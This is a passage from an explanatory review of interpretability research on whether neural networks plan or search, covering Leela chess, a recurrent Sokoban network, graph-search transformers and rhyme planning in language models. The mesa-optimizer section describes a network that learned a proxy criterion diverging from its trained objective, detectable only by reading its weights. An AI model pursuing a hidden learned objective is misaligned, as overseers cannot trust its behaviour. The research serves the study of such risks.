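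The same reasoning applies to the compositions. If Leela assigns the only winning move a probability of 40%, and wins almost always after that move and almost never otherwise (invented numbers), its predicted chance of winning should be about 40%. That is the average observed in solved puzzles. A network could produce this estimate if it had found the winning line but given it too little weight, or if it had only weakly recognized the move as promising.

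A larger gap between solved and unsolved puzzles doesn't establish look-ahead either. Leela computes its move probabilities and value estimate from the same 15 layers, so a well-learned multi-move pattern could raise both the correct move's probability and the value estimate. The value estimate can be evidence against the claim that Leela has found a win, but it can't show whether Leela found one through look-ahead or a stored pattern.

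### Experiments that could separate the two accounts

The forgotten puzzles show that an algorithm found inside a network may not determine the answer, even if it measurably affects the output. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the algorithm is missing. In some of the compositions that Leela failed, look-ahead may have supported the right move but been outweighed. To learn how much look-ahead matters, researchers have to remove it and count how many choices change, as Sandmann and colleagues did for part of their set.

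To tell whether a network is looking ahead, researchers need positions for which it can't have stored a pattern. The closest existing test used a different chess transformer, with 270 million parameters. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained it to imitate Stockfish's moves on data that excluded every position with a set of pieces that is impossible without pawn promotion, such as three white queens. It found the whole solution to 54.7% of puzzles with such sets of pieces, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles.

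That is impressive generalisation, but stored patterns might explain it. The test removed unusual sets of pieces from training but left the tactical motifs in, and a mating pattern around the enemy king can work just as well when there is an extra queen on the other side of the board.

Mészáros and colleagues also changed the rules without retraining the network. In Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, the network fell from third to fifth among six players. The other five were weakened versions of Stockfish. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network came last, though it won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. It did worse as White even though only Black's goal is new, so the change of goal can't be the whole problem, and the strange positions must matter too. Capturing pieces is also good in ordinary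 chess, so the wins as Black are poor evidence that the network can plan for a new goal.

In the exchange with Jenner and colleagues, p.b. proposed a cleaner experiment: training a network to choose moves and predict forced mates, but removing one tactical motif from the mate examples while keeping it in the move examples. A network that looks ahead could follow the moves it has learned and recognise the checkmate at the end. One that relies on stored patterns would not have learned to connect the position with mate, and p.b. expected it to fail almost completely. Jenner expected the network to handle a very narrow motif either way, and was unsure about a broad one, such as all mates on the back rank. The experiment would therefore need a broad motif and control over the training data, which rules out testing Leela as it is.

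Retraining Leela on a changed goal is easier. In a *helpmate*, both sides cooperate to checkmate one of the kings, so the pieces move as usual but the opponent's replies serve the opposite purpose. p.b. argued that if Leela has a general procedure for following moves, it should learn helpmates much faster than it could with only a collection of patterns for ordinary mates. Jenner also expected Leela to learn them faster than an untrained network, but mostly because of knowledge closer to patterns, so speed alone wouldn't distinguish the two explanations. A better test would retrain two copies of Leela, one with the known look-ahead connections disabled throughout retraining. If both learned equally fast, those connections would not be part of a reusable procedure. If the intact copy learned much faster and used the same attention heads to carry information back from later moves in cooperative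 lines, stored patterns would be a much less plausible explanation.

A smaller experiment, with no retraining, could use the readout that recovers a move from each layer to recover a predicted chance of winning as well. In the puzzle with the queen capture, the right move reaches 88% at layer 12. If the predicted chance of winning also jumps at that layer and then falls, the middle layers have evaluated where the capture leads. If it stays near 1% in every layer, and a translated readout agrees, Leela favoured the winning move without representing that it wins.

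## Reading a planning algorithm from a Sokoban network's weights

The chess experiments could show that Leela's choice of move depends on the square of a later move, but not whether look-ahead or a stored pattern causes this. A network's weights are better evidence because they determine what it computes on every input, including inputs no one has tested. Leela has too many weights for anyone to read in full, but a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban has only 1.29 million, and researchers have worked out what many of them do.

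### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight area.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on 900,000 such levels by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They gave the networks no search procedure and no model of how boxes move. In the version that researchers later analyzed, the reward is +10 for solving a level, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and −0.1 for every step, so shorter solutions score higher.

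The network that did best overall has three layers, each with 32 *channels*. A channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. A layer updates each square by combining the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. A small set of such weights is a *kernel*. The network runs through its three layers three times before each action, and each run is a *tick*. It is recurrent and keeps its activations from one action to the next.

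This network solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for the best network without recurrence and 84% for one designed to simulate future moves. When Guez and colleagues added boxes, up to seven, the recurrent network's performance fell by only 3.5%.

Recurrence seems to substitute for depth. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares Sokoban networks that use about the same computation per step. The recurrent ones did best with two to four layers, while the non-recurrent ones kept improving up to eight. We would expect this if recurrent networks spread one long computation over several steps, but this result doesn't show what they compute.

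### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They argued that a program that plans should do better when it has more time, so they made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. It then solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. A recurrent network without the grid structure did not improve with the extra steps.

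In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the network again and found a similar gain. Six of these *thinking steps* raised the solve rate on medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. On levels the network could solve only with extra time, it had been putting the first box on a target about four steps too early.

The network also sometimes delays without being forced to. It walks in a circle and touches no box, although every step costs reward. This could be aimless wandering, but several results suggest that it gives the network time to compute:

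- Six thinking steps removed about 75% of the circles that would have started in the first five steps.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the network went on to follow the same route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- When they retrained the network with a smaller penalty for standing still, it stood still more, while the total time it spent circling or standing still hardly changed.

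A search would benefit from extra time, but so would a procedure that gradually improves a single plan. The number of thinking steps a level needs is only weakly related to the number of states A* expands to solve it, so if the network searches, it probably doesn't work through states one by one as A* does.

### Plans that probes can read and change

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself in a network of the same design. They trained one probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent will push a box off it and, if so, the direction of the next such push. Another probe predicts the agent's own movements. Each probe reads only the 32 numbers one layer holds for that square, yet it predicts far better than a probe that reads the board directly.

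The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form connected routes from boxes to targets. The arrows become more accurate with each extra tick, and in many examples the routes grow from both ends. This resembles *bidirectional search*, which runs one search from the start and another from the goal until they meet.

To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the direction for the first move along it. When they made these changes in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels. In levels where the choice was which way to push a box, it pushed the box the long way in 80.6%. Directions from untrained probes produced these results in only 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively.

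In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on standard hard levels, which weren't designed to offer two routes. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance. Editing the activations redirected a box in 49.3% of attempts. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if the edit worked in any direction that didn't obviously trap the box. The network often didn't make the edited push when it would trap a box, which suggests that other information can override the edited plan.

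These results show that the network has plans and acts on them, but not that it compares alternatives. Bush and colleagues' definition of planning includes evaluating predicted consequences. Their evidence for evaluation was examples in which the arrows first trace a blocked or poor route and then change. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to find a stored value for each competing plan and failed. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

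### How the weights build a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then examined the same network's weights in *Interpreting learned search*, later published as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59, which they call *path channels*, represent planned movements. In a box-right channel, for example, strong activation on a square means that the agent plans to push a box right from there. The network stores a route as a chain of these activations on neighbouring squares.

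Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The network handles this with separate short-term and long-term channels. The short-term ones cover roughly the next 10 steps, and the long-term ones cover steps 10 to 50. Once the first box has crossed, the second box's mark moves from a long-term channel to a short-term one.

The network builds a route as follows.

1. The first weights to process the board mark short pieces of path at the boxes and the targets.
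2. *Extension kernels* lengthen these pieces. If box-right is active on one square, the forward kernel activates it on the square to the right, where the push would take the box. The backward kernel activates it on the square to the left, from which a push would bring the box here.
3. Other kernels add turns. They are much weaker, so a path usually runs straight until something stops it.
4. Extension stops when a path reaches a target or an obstacle.
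5. The network copies the box's route into the agent-movement channels, shifted to the squares where the agent must stand to push. Similar kernels then extend a route from the agent to the box.
6. A few further channels pick out the movement planned for the agent's present square, and this becomes the next action.

Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and the target is on square 7. The plan needs marks on squares 1 to 6, and the network starts with marks on 1 and 6. If each update extends the path inward by one square from both ends, two updates complete it, whereas extending it from the box alone would take five.

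The extension kernels contain part of a *transition model*, a representation of how each action changes the situation. A push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and the kernels shift the mark by the same amount. The network learned this from reward alone. But the model is incomplete, because the network computes a route for each box separately and has no single representation of the whole board after several moves.

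The network can erase paths that lead nowhere. Taufeeque and colleagues show this on a 20-by-20 level where the path growing backward from the target reaches a junction and can continue straight or turn. The straight kernel is stronger, so the path continues straight, turns at a wall and then runs into another wall. The second wall produces a strong negative activation in the path channel. The same kernels that extended the path carry this negative signal back along it, erasing the marks one after another. Once the signal has weakened the path at the junction, the other branch can grow, and it meets the path coming from the box.

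The researchers tested this explanation by making the negative activations at the wall positive. The network then stopped backing out of the dead end and tried to connect the two paths straight through the wall. They made the same change in 512 levels, at places where a mark had faded sharply next to a negative activation. The mark survived in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative activations in those channels have other uses, such as settling conflicts between paths.

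### Choosing between two equal routes

Suppose a box has to move down and to the right, with no walls in between. The agent can push it down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are equally long, but the agent has to choose which direction to push first.

In the example that Taufeeque and colleagues trace, pieces of both routes are visible by the second tick, and the box-down and box-right channels are about equally active on the box's square. The extension kernels keep lengthening both routes while the short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other wherever they are active on the same square. Each of these channels also reinforces itself. By the sixth tick, the box-down channel dominates on the box's square, and the other route fades.

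This kind of competition turns a slight lead into a decision. In an example with invented numbers, the two activations start at 0.50 for down and 0.48 for right, and each round multiplies each activation by 1.5 and subtracts half of the other.

| Round | Down | Right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

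The difference doubles each round. If the activations were exactly equal, this symmetrical rule would keep them tied. In the real weights, box-down reinforces itself more strongly than box-right does, which breaks the tie.

When the researchers set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active, which shows that the routes compete through these weights inside the Sokoban network's recurrent layers. This is much stronger evidence of competition than Cruz could get from Leela, whose moves may compete only in the final conversion of scores into probabilities.

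It also explains why the 2024 search for stored values failed. The strength of a plan's marks serves as its score, so the same activations represent both the plan and its score, and the network has no separate place that holds a number for each plan. NicholasKees and janus had warned of this kind of false negative.

### How far the explanation holds

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information those channels had accumulated. At each step, they replaced the activations of a group of channels with those the network would compute from the previous observation alone, starting with an empty memory. The channels could still respond to the board but could no longer build on earlier computation.

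| Channels reset | Number | Fall in solve rate, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

These are shares of the original solve rate, not percentage points. If the original rate was the 76.6% measured on medium levels without thinking steps, the network still solved about 32% of levels without memory in its path channels, and about 69% without memory in the others. The middle row matters because it resets as many channels as the last row but lowers the solve rate four times as much. The other channels must still carry something useful from step to step, because resetting them lowers the solve rate by 10.5%.

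The researchers also edited individual channels to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with the probes from 2024.

| What they edited | Edits that redirected the agent |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Activations found by the box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Activations found by the agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The channels work better than the probes, probably because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The agent-movement channels score low partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and it was pushing one in many of the test steps.

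Understanding the weights should also make it possible to predict and repair failures. The original network solves the level with the dead end at 20 by 20 squares but fails at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40. (To run it on large boards, the researchers replaced its final layers, which accept only one board size, with a small probe that reads off the next action.) It fails because the marks in the path channels get weaker as a path grows, and after 10 to 15 squares they are too weak to extend it. The network had trained only on small boards, where paths rarely need to be longer than that.

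The remedy was to strengthen the weights that update the network's memory. The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that solved the 40-by-40 level, but its more detailed appendix gives 1.2. In the appendix, a factor of 1.4 leaves the plan stuck in a loop on that level while the other activations change chaotically. A simplified calculation suggests why the margin is so narrow. If a mark kept 80% of its strength with each square (an invented figure), 0.1% would be left after 30 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the 80% to 96%, leaving 29% after 30 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 would raise it to 112%, so marks would get stronger as they spread, and a negative signal might no longer be able to erase them.

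This repair is also evidence that the network isn't just recalling stored patterns. No pattern learned on an eight-by-eight area could cover a path across a 40-by-40 board, but a rule for adding one more square can produce paths of any length, provided the signal persists. The evidence isn't perfectly specific to the known mechanism, because the researchers scaled all the weights that carry the memory forward. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, so something outside that mechanism also helps on large boards.

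Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of channels and extension kernels. Most of them also have the same pattern of inhibition between directions. An automatic method identified the channels, and on the first network it agreed only moderately with the researchers' hand-assigned labels. Still, the algorithm is evidently not an accident of one training run. In the first network, the pattern of inhibition appeared after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total.

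### The first path to connect

The agent loses 0.1 points with every step, so it should prefer short routes, and it usually finds them. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network doesn't do this by representing the length of each route and choosing the shortest. The strength of the marks doesn't appear to correspond to expected reward, which would fall with every extra step. Marks do fade over long distances, but in the test described below, the longer of two paths ends up with the stronger marks.

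The preference for short paths arises because paths grow at a limited speed, so a short path usually connects a box to a target before a long one does. If both ends advance by v squares per tick, a path of L squares connects after about L/(2v) ticks. At one square per tick, a path of 7 squares takes about 3.5 ticks and a path of 13 about 6.5. The path that connects first gets stronger and suppresses competing paths, which may never be completed.

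Here, the order of arrival is a proxy for route length, which would take more computation to compare. To compare lengths directly, the network would have to finish both paths, count the squares in each and compare the totals. The order of arrival requires no computation beyond extending the paths, which the network has to do anyway.

Breadth-first search relies on the same fact. It examines every path of n steps before any path of n + 1, so the first path to reach the goal is a shortest one. The network isn't guaranteed to find a shortest path, because its proxy is accurate only if competing paths start together and grow at the same speed. Turns, for example, depend on weaker kernels, so the network might choose a slightly longer, straighter route over one with many turns.

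The researchers used this to make the network take the longer route. In their test level, a box can reach the target by a path of 13 squares on the left or 7 on the right. They wrote most of both paths into the network's activations before it started, leaving a two-square gap in each. Both paths reached the target, but the longer one arrived with stronger activation because it finished along a straight line. The network chose it and erased the shorter one. When they left a gap of three squares in the long path and two in the short one, the network chose the short path.

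The network's choice changed with the size of the gap, while the board and the lengths of the routes stayed the same. If it had compared lengths, it would have chosen the right-hand path both times, and a fixed preference for the left would have led it to the left-hand path both times. The test measures the proxy's effect on the decision because it changes the proxy and holds the target fixed. It also went further than the experiment by Bush and colleagues, who made the agent take a long route by suppressing the short one. Here the agent took the long route even though the short one was not suppressed. But the evidence comes from a single constructed level, and the result with equal gaps shows that strength on arrival matters as well as time.

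A probe alone would probably have given the wrong answer. Besides choosing actions, the network estimates its future reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that a probe reading a whole layer could recover this estimate almost perfectly. They think such a probe indirectly counts the squares that the agent will step on. The network's own estimate probably depends on a similar count of active squares in the path channels. The network therefore contains information about the plan's length and uses it to estimate reward, but not to choose between paths. The reward estimate helps guide training and doesn't affect which action the agent takes.

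### Whether it is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues say their network settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. In slides titled *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the same team defines search, or optimization, as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. The slides list the parts of the network that the team identified as the plans, the transition model and "sort of a value function".

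There is a good case that the network performs internal search in the sense of claim C. It represents alternative routes at the same time, and its kernels compute where each push would take a box. Walls weaken a route and targets strengthen it, and the resulting strengths determine which route the agent follows. Experiments that changed the weights or activations support each of these steps except the role of targets, for which the evidence comes mainly from inspecting the weights. No comparable account exists for Leela.

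The stricter definition by Hubinger and colleagues also requires an explicitly represented objective, and the case for that is weaker. Some channels mark the target squares, so the network does represent the goal. But nothing in it represents the preference for short routes, which results from how fast paths grow. A path's score is also inseparable from the path itself, so a researcher can't point to one component that takes in a plan and returns its value, as one could with Shannon's evaluation formula. Whether the network counts as a mesa-optimizer depends on whether "explicitly represented" covers a criterion spread across the weights that build the plans. On a strict reading it doesn't, and "learned search with an implicit objective" would be a more accurate description.

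The network illustrates why Hubinger and colleagues cared about the question. Training rewarded short solutions, but the network learned to favour paths that connected early, and the two criteria gave different answers when the researchers gave one path a head start. The difference is harmless in ordinary levels. Finding it required reading the weights, because a network that compared path lengths would usually have behaved the same way.

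Much of the network also remains unexplained. The researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and some of those 21 seem to matter on harder levels. Paths tend to grow toward boxes and targets within about 10 to 15 squares instead of spreading in every direction. This must save computation, but nobody knows how the network does it. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the network's final plan for no apparent reason.

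The largest gap in the explanation is how the agent coordinates its plans for different boxes. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which can shorten the total walk. The known mechanism finds a route for each box but doesn't explain when the agent switches between them. In one level from Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 paper, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target until time runs out. We would expect this mistake from a network that plans for each box separately, but in most levels the agent avoids such conflicts, and no one has yet found the mechanism for this in the weights.

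## Testing transformers and language models for planning

Researchers could read much of the Sokoban network's algorithm from its weights because the network is small. Most language models are hundreds or thousands of times larger, and a transformer can't run its layers again when a problem needs more steps. Some researchers have therefore trained small transformers on puzzles with a known solution method, then checked whether the networks learned that method. Others have looked inside full-sized language models for signs that they choose a word before writing the words that lead up to it.

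### Finding paths in small trees

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The network receives the tree's connections in random order, along with the root and a goal at the end of some branch. It then outputs the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

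The network learned to work backwards from the goal, which is much easier than starting at the root because every node has only one parent. Starting at the root would require exploring to find which child leads to the goal. Suppose the connections are 1→2, 1→3, 3→4 and 4→5, with root 1 and goal 5. The first layer attaches each parent to its child. The second layer then finds 4, the parent of 5, the third finds 3, and the fourth finds the root, so the next node on the path must be 3. Six layers can trace back five connections this way.

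Brinkmann and colleagues tested this explanation by *causal scrubbing*, which replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another that should be equivalent for that component if the explanation is right. For example, if two trees have the same node three steps above the goal, the fourth layer's attention head should produce interchangeable outputs for them, however much the trees differ elsewhere. These swaps left performance almost unchanged for paths of up to five connections.

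The network handles longer paths in two other ways. It climbs from several other nodes at the same time, stores the resulting pieces of path at token positions it no longer needs, and joins them in the last layers. Replacing these stored pieces had no effect on paths of up to four connections and a clear effect on paths longer than five. The network also raises the probability of child nodes that have children. Having children is an easily computed proxy for being on the path, since a node without children is a dead end unless it is the goal.

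The main method avoids internal search, in the sense of claim C, by climbing from the goal. The climb never involves a choice, so the network has no alternatives to compare. The fallback rule does compare the children, but it checks only whether each one has children of its own.

### Searching larger graphs

In most graphs, several arrows can lead to the same node, so working backward also involves choices. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to choose the next node on a path through loop-free graphs of this kind. They measured difficulty by *lookahead*, roughly the number of steps the network must follow before it reaches the goal or exhausts the other branches.

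The training data made a large difference. Random graphs usually have a lookahead of only one or two, and a six-layer network trained on them did badly at larger values, such as five. The researchers then designed graphs in which all lookaheads were equally common and shortcuts didn't help. A network trained on these was almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes, with lookaheads of up to 20. Another network, trained only on lookaheads of up to 12, could also handle 13 and 14 but no higher.

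To find the algorithm, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights to see which ones mattered, then worked out what information each one carried. They concluded that the network stores, for each node, a set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer takes a node at the edge of this set, copies that node's own set, and merges the two sets. If one layer has recorded that node 1 leads to 3 and that 3 leads to 5, the next layer can record that 1 leads to 5. The distance covered can double with each layer.

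A network that did this for every node would be searching without a heuristic, following all the branches at once and determining exactly which of them reach the goal. But the analysis doesn't fully establish that the network does this. It counted an example as explained if the merging operations covered the path from the start to the goal, even if the network hadn't worked out where the wrong branches lead. The researchers note that the network could instead store the nodes from which a given node is reachable. It could then work backward from the goal and pass the test without evaluating the branches it rejects.

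Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 different starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. A lack of layers can't explain this, because eight layers would cover 256 steps if each doubled the number covered. Larger networks didn't learn the task more reliably either. The researchers concluded that standard training would not teach future transformers to search, though they acknowledged that much larger models might behave differently.

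Later research explains part of the difficulty. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied the related task of deciding which pairs of nodes have a path between them. Two-layer transformers trained on random 20-node graphs were almost perfect on new random graphs, but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains, or of two separate groups whose members are all directly linked to each other.

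The researchers trace this failure to a shortcut, which is counting each node's connections. In a random graph, two nodes with many connections probably have a path between them, so the count is a good proxy. But it fails on a graph made of two separate groups of ten nodes, with every node connected to the other nine in its group, because there is no path between the groups.

Ye and colleagues used a simplified transformer to prove under what conditions training favours the shortcut. The exact method starts with a table A that marks which nodes are neighbours. The kth power of A marks the pairs at most k steps apart. Each layer multiplies three copies of its input together, which triples the distance covered, so L layers cover 3^L steps. The proof that they can't cover more assumes that no weight is negative, but networks trained without this restriction had the same limit.

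Training on graphs within the limit favours the exact method, because the shortcut makes mistakes on nodes in separate parts of the graph. If a graph contains connected nodes too far apart for the exact method, only the shortcut can get them right, so training on that graph strengthens the shortcut. When Ye and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer transformer only on graphs within its limit of nine steps, it also learned to handle the separate chains.

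Two networks of the same design can therefore do equally well on ordinary test graphs, even though one follows paths and the other counts connections. The difference shows only on unusual graphs, where the proxy and the target give different answers. Some kinds of graph don't require the network to follow paths. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalisation on separate chains. It suggests that a few coordinates can describe a node's place in a grid, and that connectivity is easy to infer from them. A network that used coordinates would not need to follow a path, just as a program doesn't need to follow one to compute Manhattan distance.

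### Traces of the branch not taken

Claim C requires the network to hold information about options it rejects. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) looked for this information in transformers trained on path-finding problems with more than one correct branch. In short problems, the activations before the answer held 7.6 times as much information about the correct branch the network didn't choose as about an unrelated decoy. In long problems, the ratio was only 1.45, and accuracy was 60%, compared with 92% in short problems.

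We would expect this if the networks compared branches, but *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) explains why such measurements aren't enough to show that they did. A network may contain information about a possible future without having worked through it. A probe may also identify the rejected option by elimination if there are only two routes and it can detect which one the model chose.

Sion designed pairs of small text-described worlds to prevent this. The model makes the same choice in both worlds of a pair, and any information a probe could use for elimination is also the same, but the worlds differ in which unchosen route continues onward. A probe that uses only the shared information must give the same answer in both worlds, so it can't be right more than half the time. Sion's probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance, though it may have missed information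 in the model.

### A rhyme planned in advance

Research on language models usually tests for something simpler than search. It tests whether an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word later (*forward planning*) and also affects the words leading up to it (*backward planning*).

The best-known evidence comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, so it represented at least two candidates at once. The researchers had expected the model to choose "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line.

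Several experiments showed that the model used these features:

- When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features and boosted a feature for "green", the final word changed only if they did so at the line break.
- The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", by way of features that are active before comparisons. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model chose words that led to "habit" instead.
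- The researchers inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After a first line about falling rain, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green."

This is strong evidence of both forward and backward planning, but the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some of the features.

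The "rabbit" result is weaker evidence of internal search. The model uses "habit" when "rabbit" is suppressed, so "habit" was a real alternative. But claim C also requires the model to represent what would follow from each candidate and choose on that basis. The model could have preferred "rabbit" simply because rabbits go with carrots, and then built a line around it. Committing early to one word is look-ahead along a single path, even if another word was available at the start.

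### Planning in open models

Outside researchers can't examine Claude's activations, so later studies used models with public weights. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences where a small word depends on a later one. A model continuing "Someone who handles financial records is", for example, must write "an" before "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an", in over 80% of the cases that needed it. Smaller models often got the answer right but wrote an earlier word that didn't fit it, as in "there are 1 dog".

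Hanna and Ameisen also found features for the coming word in the middle-sized models. Multiplying these features by five corrected many cases where a model had wrongly written "a", while setting them to zero made successful models fail more often. They also tested whether the "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" directly, without any planning mechanism. When they froze all the other features, the effect was much weaker, so most of it must pass through intermediate features, such as one for choosing between "a" and "an".

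They found much less planning in couplets. When they changed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, the larger models often switched to the new rhyme, which showed forward planning. The rest of the second line changed too, but the new wording didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach, so there was little backward planning.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reached a more positive conclusion, that planning is universal in models from 1 billion parameters up, though weaker in small ones. The team tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they computed the average difference in activations between first lines with the two endings, and added it at a single word while the model was running. They also removed the first line and the last word of each couplet, then asked the model to fill in the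 missing word. If the model had prepared the rhyme, the remaining words should lead to it even without the first line. All 23 models restored the original rhyme more often than chance.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each of three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But when the researchers replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, only one model regularly switched to that rhyme.

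| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

In the large Gemma model, five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. The figures come from only five pairs of poems, but the gap between this model and the others is too large to be due to chance.

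### Why the studies disagree

The studies' measurements conflict less than their conclusions do. Maar and colleagues also found that changing the line break had a pronounced effect only in a few models, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Most of their results come from changing the last word of the first line. That word determines what rhymes, so changing it is rather like editing the prompt. A model that chose its rhyme at the last moment would also produce the new rhyme, by attending to the altered word. Getting a new rhyme this way therefore doesn't show that the model had planned it in advance.

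Patching the line break tests whether a model stores a plan there. If the patch doesn't change the rhyme, the model isn't necessarily improvising. A transformer can look back at the first line each time it writes a word, so it can work out the required rhyme repeatedly and prepare for it without storing it at the line break.

The two tests of backward planning also differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while testing whether the new wording made that rhyme more likely. The push may have been strong enough to produce the rhyme whatever the wording, which would hide any preparation in the wording. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the wording could make the rhyme more likely. But a model that starts preparing only a word or two before the end can also pass their test. Hanna and Ameisen found signs of such late preparation too,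 in features that set up short phrases such as "in the night". Together, the studies suggest that many open models prepare rhymes over short distances, but that few store a rhyme at the line break and use it from there.

A definition of planning can also exclude some kinds of plan. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and colleagues counted a model as planning only if it had a feature that points to a specific future word and changes both that word and the words before it. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model had no such feature for the carrot couplet. It ended its line with "a crunchy habit", and the features for "habit" mattered only at the last word. But Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen models represent a rhyme with separate features for its vowel and its final consonant. A plan stored that way might not point to any particular word, so this definition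 could miss it.

The same Gemma model did plan in some programming problems. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second elements, which Python numbers as element 1. A feature for this "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead and left the rule out. It improvised on other problems, and sometimes at successive words in the same program. A claim that a language model plans therefore needs to specify the task.

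### Arithmetic from many rough rules

Language models can also get exact answers without looking ahead or following a standard method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models solve problems such as 226 − 68. They used activation patching to find the important components, then replaced the output of everything else with its average. In Llama3-8B, the important components alone preserved 96% of the model's performance. In each middle and late layer, about 200 individual units, or 1.5%, were enough.

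Most of these units follow simple rules. One is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of numbers in that range. Others respond to different properties of the numbers. None of them computes 158, but together they raise its probability more than that of any other number. The researchers matched 91% of the most important units to such a rule, though they required only 60% overlap for a match.

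Lindsey and colleagues found a similar division of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining these results gives 95.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a collection of stored patterns. Each heuristic is a proxy that takes little compute and narrows down the answer, so claim B holds. But claim C fails, because the model scores possible answers the way an image classifier scores labels, without working out what would follow from choosing one.

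Claim A needs similar care with language models. Human poets often choose a rhyme before writing the line, and language models learn to imitate their poems. A model's couplets can therefore approximate the results of planning whether or not the model plans.

### Why language is a harder test

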